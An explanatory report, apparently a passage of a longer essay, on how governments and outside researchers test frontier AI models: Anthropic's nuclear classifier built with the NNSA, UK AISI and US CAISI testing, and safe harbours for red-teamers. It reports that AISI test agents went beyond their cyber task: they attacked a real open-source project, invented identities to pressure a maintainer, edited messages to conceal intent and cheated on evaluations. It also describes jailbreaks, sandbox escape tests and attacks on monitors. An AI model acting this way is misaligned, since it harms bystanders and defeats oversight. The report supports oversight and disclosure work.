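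They still had to test the classifier, but neither side could share its best test material because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the cycle. Anthropic writes that the hardest part was bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company, rather than the technical work.

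Anthropic and the NNSA each had something the other lacked. Anthropic could presumably have built a cruder filter from public sources, one that flagged anything close to bomb design, but it would have been guessing where the real danger starts. The NNSA's laboratories employ plenty of people who could train a classifier, but the agency doesn't run Claude and can't see what users type into it, so it needed the company mainly for access to the conversations and the ability to filter them. The work was voluntary. The agency defined the hazard and checked the labels, while Anthropic decided whether to deploy the classifier and on how much of its traffic.

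### What some 300 prompts can show

Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Those percentages show roughly how many of the 300 prompts were harmful. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals 5.2% multiplied by the harmful share of the prompts. That share is therefore about 73%. About 220 prompts were harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 were harmless.

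Eighty harmless prompts are a small sample from which to conclude that a classifier never raises false alarms. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which is 3.75% for 80 prompts. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out rates up to about 3.75%.

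A rate of 3.75% would mean 37,500 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics. Conversations about unrelated topics are unlikely to trigger the classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a different set of classifiers, built to stop universal jailbreaks, refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 conversations in a million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of that traffic has nothing to do with weapons. But Anthropic would have needed to test about 6,000 harmless prompts, with no false alarms, to show that the nuclear classifier's rate was as low as 0.05%.

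Even a low rate of false alarms matters when real attempts are rare. If ten out of a million nuclear conversations came from someone who wanted a weapon, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them. If it also flagged one in a thousand harmless conversations, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and reviewers would have to read roughly a hundred harmless conversations for every real attempt.

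The detection rate is more certain because it is based on more prompts. With about 11 misses in 220, the true miss rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 3% and 9%. That range may not hold for real conversations, because Anthropic describes the artificial prompts as "clear examples" of harmful and harmless exchanges, whereas somebody who really wanted help with a weapon would try to look like a student or an engineer. The prompts also came from the same collaboration as the list of indicators, so a high score shows that the classifier has learned what the NNSA told Anthropic to look for. It is little evidence of how the classifier handles dangerous conversations that the list leaves out, which only the agency can judge.

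### What happened on real traffic

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude conversations as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier soon flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with what it calls hierarchical summarization, a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together, giving the system enough context to identify them as harmless.

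The classifier did not keep its clean score with real users, roughly as one would expect from the arithmetic. This is a minor failure, because a false alarm seems to add only some reviewing work. Anthropic describes the classifier as flagging conversations and doesn't mention it cutting them off. If Anthropic used it to block answers, the same errors would deny answers to students and journalists.

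The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is thinner. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This was a better test than one the red-teamers knew about, but Anthropic didn't report how many prompts they sent, or a false-positive or false-negative rate on live traffic, so outsiders have to trust its statement that the classifier "still performed well".

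### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI. She told WIRED that Anthropic's promise to keep Claude from helping to build a nuclear bomb is a magic trick and security theatre. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarises her reasoning that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was not trained on nuclear secrets, it has none for the classifier to protect.

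This is a serious objection to the idea that the classifier keeps secrets from leaking. Anthropic had no obvious way to train Claude on classified weapon designs, and a model can't reproduce a document it wasn't trained on.

It is less persuasive as an argument that the classifier is useless. Phillips hadn't seen any secrets either, and the government still thought his design worth classifying. If a student can assemble something dangerous from public information, a model trained on most of the public literature might do the same for someone less able than Phillips. In its announcement, Anthropic justifies the work by saying that models are becoming more capable and that it needs to watch whether they start to provide dangerous technical knowledge. On that view, the classifier is partly a precaution and could be worth having even if today's Claude has nothing dangerous to reveal.

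The Phillips case also supports the opposite view. He produced only a design on paper, and building a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply. If getting the material is the main obstacle, help with the design adds less to the risk than one might infer from the secrecy around it.

The NNSA's red-teaming results would settle the matter, because they show how much Claude could tell a would-be weapon builder. The agency's decision to go on and write the indicators is weak evidence that its staff found something worth guarding against, though an agency might do that as a precaution after finding nothing. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf makes a related complaint about another Anthropic product, apparently its restricted cybersecurity model. She says that withholding a model in the name of safety "obscures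 experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Secrecy is better justified in the nuclear case, but it still keeps anyone without a clearance from checking the claims independently.

### Dependence on one agency

Anthropic said that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. It is unclear whether any had done so by late 2026. The software may well be easy to copy, but under Anthropic's blueprint each developer would also work in partnership with the NNSA, so wider adoption depends on one agency's time and goodwill.

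In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* recounts. The Pentagon had wanted unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute didn't involve the classifier, but the order also applied to the Energy Department. An NNSA spokesperson said that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

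In August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the wider restrictions, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. The effect of the Energy Department's review on the nuclear work is not publicly known. An existing classifier can keep running without the agency, but nobody at Anthropic could properly update the indicators or check the labels for a new version.

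The government also depends on industry. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, said in June that the government "can no longer set the pace" with AI and that procurement cycles of five to seven years would leave it behind, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. That month NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for secret nuclear data, set up with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic is a partner in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, so the department that helps to judge Claude's nuclear risks also wants to use Claude in its laboratories.

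Williams's remark concerns computing, so it is weaker support than it seems for Schmidt's view that government can't keep up. The physics of nuclear weapons changes very slowly. An indicator that the NNSA wrote in 2025 will probably still describe a dangerous conversation two or three model generations later, so the agency has an advantage over people who test the models themselves.

### Biology and cybersecurity

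No single agency could give a developer the equivalent of the NNSA's list for biology. Governments hold some secrets, such as intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, but most of the relevant knowledge is in universities, companies and published papers. Anthropic has relied more on its own judgement and on hired outsiders in this field. According to its *Transparency Hub*, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5 based on its own assessments.

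Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the Anthropic system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Anthropic has published no comparable test of the nuclear classifier. No biologist can tell Anthropic which biology requests are dangerous with the authority that the NNSA has on nuclear weapons. Anthropic could still reuse parts of the nuclear method, particularly having outside specialists label artificial prompts, and a panel of biologists could do the labelling. They would presumably disagree with one another more often than the NNSA's staff do, but other biologists could read and challenge their reasons.

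In cybersecurity, some of the knowledge has flowed from the company to the government. During an exercise with US intelligence agencies, Anthropic's Mythos model identified weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours, an unnamed official said in the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official added that the model couldn't necessarily exploit a weakness as quickly as it found it. The agencies contributed the systems and learned of flaws that the systems' owners hadn't known about.

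Experts also disputed the government's judgement of the hazard. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after raising a possible security issue. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone, but said the concern didn't warrant it. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to withdraw the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models for security work. Some had an interest in keeping a useful tool, but they could compare it with its rivals themselves, whereas nobody outside government can make such a comparison with the NNSA's indicators.

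A list of indicators would also be harder to write for cybersecurity. A request to find flaws in software reads the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief, so the classifier would need information about who is asking and whether they have permission. The NNSA's method doesn't supply that information, and for privately owned software the government often doesn't have it either.

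## The British and American government institutes that test models

The NNSA could tell Anthropic what a dangerous conversation about nuclear weapons looks like because the American government has studied those weapons since the 1940s. No government knew as much about AI models, so those that wanted to test the models themselves had to recruit people and write the tests from scratch. Britain did so through the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institutes' record is probably the most direct evidence on Schmidt's claim that nobody in government could get this right.

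### How the two institutes came about

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the British institute in November 2023, the month of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments had to understand AI better before they could make effective rules for it, so the institute was set up to do research. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the institute does not approve or ban models. It also has no legal power to make a company hand one over.

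By February 2024, AISI had brought in 23 researchers, along with leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and had begun testing models before their release. A progress report from May described the project as "a startup inside the government". By then it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests and with which it competes for staff.

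AISI pays less than the industry does, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing top technical people into government. Schmidt's milder complaint of April 2023 was that very few people in government understood the technology. The British government, at least, was therefore able to fix this in about a year. Money helped, since AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to a Bloomberg report (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Business Standard).

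Funding affects an institute's test results as well as its hiring. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better-equipped tester. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this establishing a "lower bound" on capability. The bound depends partly on computing power. In 2026 AISI found that letting AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) use more computing power changed both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. An institute with too little computing power would tend to report that models are safer than they are.

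The US AI Safety Institute began at about the same time as its British counterpart, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement and standards agency. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access, research and staff. The American institute had no statute of its own, and *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, urged Congress to authorise it formally.

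A new president can easily reshape a body that exists by executive decision. Under Donald Trump, the American institute became CAISI in June 2025, four months after the British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Unlike AISI, CAISI is part of the government with the most power over the companies it tests, which became important in 2026.

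### A test from agreement to publication

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows roughly how a test before release goes.

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement between the institute and the developer. The developer provides the model, often in a form that customers never get. AISI can switch off the developer's classifiers during its cyber tests. The safeguards themselves are tested separately, and the developer has to leave them on for those tests.

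AISI runs sets of tests that took its staff thousands of hours to build. The tests cover cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, agents acting on their own, the strength of safeguards and effects on society. For cyber-attacks it uses simulated networks called "ranges". An agent might have to find a protected piece of data in the network, working through many steps without help. The institute can also use information that private testers don't have. In October 2024 AISI argued that state testers are uniquely able to build national security knowledge into their tests, much as the NNSA did for nuclear weapons.

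AISI gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them, and publishes some results on its website. It tested Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026. On 28 September it published a finding that Astra, without being asked, carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a rate of 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

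AISI published this result even though it was unwelcome for a flagship product, which is some evidence of independence. But the result became public 25 days after the release had begun. The dates don't show whether OpenAI had this figure when it judged its safeguards sufficient. Even if it did, AISI could not have held the model back. AISI does the testing, which is one of the four jobs involved in safeguarding AI, and it influences the other three only if the developer listens.

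### What the institutes found and the companies fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes in September 2025.

In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software on the user's behalf, and found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI's staff then combined them with a weakness in the AI model itself and got past those protections about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI reporting it.

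AISI focused on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of safeguards, versions of the model that don't refuse requests, and the written reasoning of the company's internal monitors. This is much more than black-box access. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led the company to change its software, how it enforces its rules or how it trains its classifiers.

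*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the government teams' tests of Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. The teams found several weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak. Anthropic restructured the safeguard in response, because patching that one flaw would have left the underlying problem in place. In a post published the same month, AISI described its work with Anthropic and a second company as voluntary and continuing.

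The case for letting companies design safeguards assumes that developers know enough to protect their own models. The ChatGPT Agent flaws are fairly direct evidence against this. OpenAI's engineers knew the product better than CAISI did but still misjudged the danger. CAISI's staff were better at seeing how an attacker might combine a conventional software flaw with a weakness in an AI model, and a government can hire people with this expertise in attack.

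These accounts don't suggest that the institutes should have designed the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic made all the repairs, and did so quickly because they controlled the systems. The companies also chose what to disclose, so we know much less about any vulnerabilities they left alone than about the ones they fixed.

The institutes have kept finding weaknesses since. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models (Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). Two months later, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Several hours is an improvement,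 but it is not long for a determined attacker, and automation may shorten it again.

By July 2026 AISI was also attacking the monitors that developers use internally to watch their AI agents. Customers never see those monitors and can't complain if they fail, so outside testing probably does more good there than on a chatbot's refusals, which thousands of users test every day.

### AISI's own agents attack real people

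On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of their systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The data came from an AI agent that was supposed to be solving a cyber range. The agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published within about a week, describes what the agent did to get the code accepted. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also sent files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

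Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. A maintainer rejected the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a sealed environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

The institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents went beyond their task in 10 of those runs, and AISI counted 19 separate actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages should not be read as the rates at which the models attack strangers, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, and later agents picked up what it had left, so the runs were not independent. AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

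Several of the causes lay with AISI:

- It had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.
- It had not told the agents to stay off real systems.
- In some runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended scope.
- No monitor was watching the evaluation as it ran, which is why behaviour that began on 25 July went unnoticed until the 28th.

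The bad prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI had plenty of warning, much of it from its own research. In March 2026 it published a test of whether agents can break out of sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run them. In April it described an agent that had worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was running it. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff understood the general danger well, but they had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models. The institute admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

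AISI reacted well once it noticed the problem. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, and it released a 35-page technical report that sets out five possible contributing factors, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. It also said it intended to work with the non-profit evaluator METR on an independent review.

The companies made similar mistakes that year. Anthropic found four incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose. A public tester isn't automatically safer than a company, because it works with the same models, stripped of the same safeguards, and can misjudge them in the same way.

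AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made the three changes it had promised: it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed the design of the tests and their surroundings. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, helped. AISI called this a first phase and said it could resume "most" of its evaluations.

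### CAISI and the White House

On 5 May 2026, CAISI widened its access to models by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI can also test in classified environments. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

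Forty is a respectable number for a small office, but outsiders can't learn from the count what CAISI found or whether a developer changed anything as a result. Classified testing lets CAISI ask models questions that it couldn't safely ask elsewhere, but it also makes the results harder to learn, because the answers may never become public.

These agreements are voluntary, like AISI's. But a company that turns CAISI down is refusing a government that can stop it from serving foreign customers, as the administration did to Anthropic in June. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the president's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, Reuters reported in *US reverses course on Britain's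 testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

CAISI was built to measure what models can do, while the White House has been deciding who may have them. The administration could restrict a model that CAISI had found harmless, or allow one that CAISI had concerns about. The June order against Anthropic was a political decision, and good measurement inside the government did not prevent more than 100 security specialists from disputing it.

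### Britain loses its place in the queue

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, although some American organisations did get access. British officials told the *Financial Times* they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

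Parliament was already impatient with AISI for other reasons. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, had asked in July to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and work. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months and had finally offered a date during a parliamentary recess. Elected representatives should be able to question a public body more easily than a company, but Byrne had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI.

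Later that month, Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Byrne that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic told the institute who had the model but not why.

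On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Two days earlier the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

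The American reason for going first is understandable. If a model can find flaws in government networks, the government would want to repair them before anyone else has the model, even an ally. The request also concerned the order of testing and did not forbid British tests. But developers often release a model soon after finishing it, so if American agencies took most of the available time, Britain would have too little left to test the model usefully before release.

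The restriction lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a *Telegraph* report from 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The *Telegraph* gave more weight to Narayan's own lobbying.

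When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan was confident about the latest models but said that a country that depends on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reports.

### What voluntary access means for a public body

AISI had the same expertise, staff, tests and computers during those 17 days as in August, when it had a new OpenAI model to examine. But its expertise was of limited use without a model to test, and in September two companies and a foreign government decided whether it would have one.

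AISI can still open an account like anyone else once a company releases a model to the public, though this gives it only black-box access. It couldn't do this with Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners could use.

The institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's permission because the developers publish the weights. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. AISI also estimated that month that the best recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. An institute with no access to closed models could therefore still study similar capabilities, roughly four to seven months late. This would help it understand attackers who rely on open models, but it would come too late to influence the release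 of a new closed model.

A tester that depends on developers' invitations may also soften its criticism to keep its access, and a right of access would make it easier to be frank. AISI's publications so far suggest that it hasn't held back, since it has reported simulated supply-chain attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and fake identities invented by Anthropic's Mythos 5. But nobody outside can check what it has chosen not to publish, or which tests it didn't propose because the developer might have objected.

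However, voluntary cooperation has given AISI access that a legal minimum might not. OpenAI gave it prototypes of safeguards and the reasoning of internal monitors. A company that shares material only because the law requires it would probably share less and have its lawyers present.

### Should the law guarantee access?

Members of Parliament had been asking for binding rules well before the dispute. In the Commons on 20 May 2026, one asked whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient, given warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks. The minister replied that regulations already apply to AI at the point of use and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither gives AISI a right to see an unreleased model. In the Lords on 4 June, a speaker wanted the government's principles for AI put into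 law and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, as calling the official approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

In October, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. With such reports, the government learns of a failure only after it has happened. A right of access before release would go further, and Parliament would need to settle which models it covers, how long before release AISI receives them, whether AISI gets versions without safeguards, and what happens to a company that refuses.

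Britain would have difficulty enforcing such a law because none of the major developers is based there. It could make access a condition of selling in the British market, but if the American government then told a company not to share, the company would have to break one country's rules or keep its product out of Britain. Anthropic responded to the June order by switching off the affected models for everyone, which is not encouraging. A British statute would have given AISI a stronger claim to Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic had withheld it by choice, but it would have helped much less against a request from the White House.

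An American statute would not face that problem, and its critics worry more about how officials would use it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour giving the US government more insight into automated AI research and more capacity to understand it, but want to avoid new regulatory machinery that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. The worry became more concrete in 2026, when the White House was already deciding who may have a model, without a statute. Requiring the administration to see every model before release would give it a convenient moment to make such decisions.

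A statute could arguably limit this discretion as well as create it. Congress could give CAISI a right to test models and publish the results, leave decisions about release to someone else, and protect CAISI's director from being dismissed over an awkward finding. CAISI's access now depends on agreements that the administration has already rewritten once.

Industry objects that regulation would add costs and delays. Carla Baker, who directs British policy at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, welcomed the government's interest in incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Her warning is a stronger argument against a licensing system, in which a company waits for permission, than against a duty to share a model with testers. AISI already tests models before release, and no one has shown that this delays products much. A duty to share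 could still cause delays if it applied to every minor update, so the law would need a threshold. Developers would be better than Parliament at explaining which updates change a model's capabilities.

AISI's three-day containment failure in July raises questions about how much access it should have. Anyone who wants the law to give it the most dangerous models, with their safeguards removed, has to show that it can contain them. The changes it made by October are a reasonable start, but a right of access would be easier to defend if an outside body checked the institute's security, for much the same reasons that people propose outside checks on developers.

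Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation could end AISI's dependence on goodwill, but they focus on making the institute less reliant on early access. They want it to help British testing firms grow, set requirements that an accreditation body could use to certify them, and research verification, the technology for checking what an AI system or its developer is doing. AISI has an advantage in helping testing firms grow because several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, the free testing software it released in 2024. These measures would give Britain influence over how others test even when its own testers have to wait for access. But they wouldn't let the British government find out what an unreleased model can do, which was the reason for building the institute.

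## Researchers who test models without a company's agreement

AISI has contacts at OpenAI, but academic and independent researchers often have only an ordinary customer account, which they may lose for running a test.

Anyone testing a model's protections has to get round them and draw out the answers they are meant to block. Developers' usage policies generally forbid both. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared seven companies' policies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) and found an appeals process at only three. They also knew of public-interest researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so nobody else can check those cases.

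In one public case, the artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen's account several times without warning or explanation. Such suspensions soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses, which makes it hard to open a new account.

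A lawsuit is less likely than a ban but would be much worse. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or in ways that exceed it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who break the technical locks on copyrighted material. It isn't clear how either law applies to someone who uses prompts to get a chatbot to break its rules. But when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and because the policy concerns security flaws, it may not cover other research, such as a study of hate speech.

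Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose milder subjects to stay out of trouble, or share their results only with close contacts. Meta's Llama models are popular with red-teamers partly because testing an open-weight model requires no account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among colleagues and leaves out people who gave up on such research. Fear of trouble probably does prevent some work, but nobody has measured how much.

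### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. The 2024 paper had 23 authors, including Southen. Most were from universities such as MIT, Princeton and Stanford. The group asked companies to make two voluntary promises.

The first is legal. A company would agree not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive its terms of service as far as the research requires. In return, researchers would test only the permitted systems and leave other people's data alone. They would report flaws promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

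The most important condition in "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" is that the company must not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. That gave little assurance to researchers about to publish results that would embarrass the company.

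The second promise protects researchers' accounts from wrongful suspension. Under one version, a university or non-profit would vet researchers in advance, give them access through its own keys, and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. A company that didn't want to share control could instead offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

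Before the paper was published, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors thought the scope was still unclear.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers whom third parties sue over authorised work. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) names no company that had signed up at the launch. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so it would not stop a stranger from suing a researcher whose test agent reached the stranger's computer, much as AISI's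 agents reached real people in July.

### One flaw that got fixed and one that met silence

In late 2023 a team outside OpenAI discovered that GPT-3.5 could reveal personal information from its training data, including parts of names, phone numbers and email addresses. The researchers worked with OpenAI to make sure it fixed the flaw before they published. A *Wired* article, reprinted as OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), gives this account.

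This went very well. Outside researchers found a flaw the company had missed, the company fixed it, and the public found out afterwards. But it depended on a researcher reaching the right people at a company that wanted to listen.

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote to xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), published the following August, describes only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper couldn't tell whether anybody had read the report, let alone fixed the flaw. He and Gleave suspect that companies have a reason to stay quiet, because a record that they knew of a risk might later help someone sue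 them.

### One report for every affected developer

By March 2025 more than 30 researchers, including some who had found the GPT-3.5 flaw, had proposed a common procedure for reporting AI flaws. Shayne Longpre, the proposal's lead author, called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the plan's three parts: a standard report form, the same safe harbours, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass on reports and track how developers respond.

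Software security offers a precedent for handling the flaws these researchers find. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It tells the affected companies, gives them time to prepare a fix, and then publishes an advisory. AI needs a similar system because its flaws often transfer between models. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may work on several others, and those developers stay exposed if the finder tells only the first.

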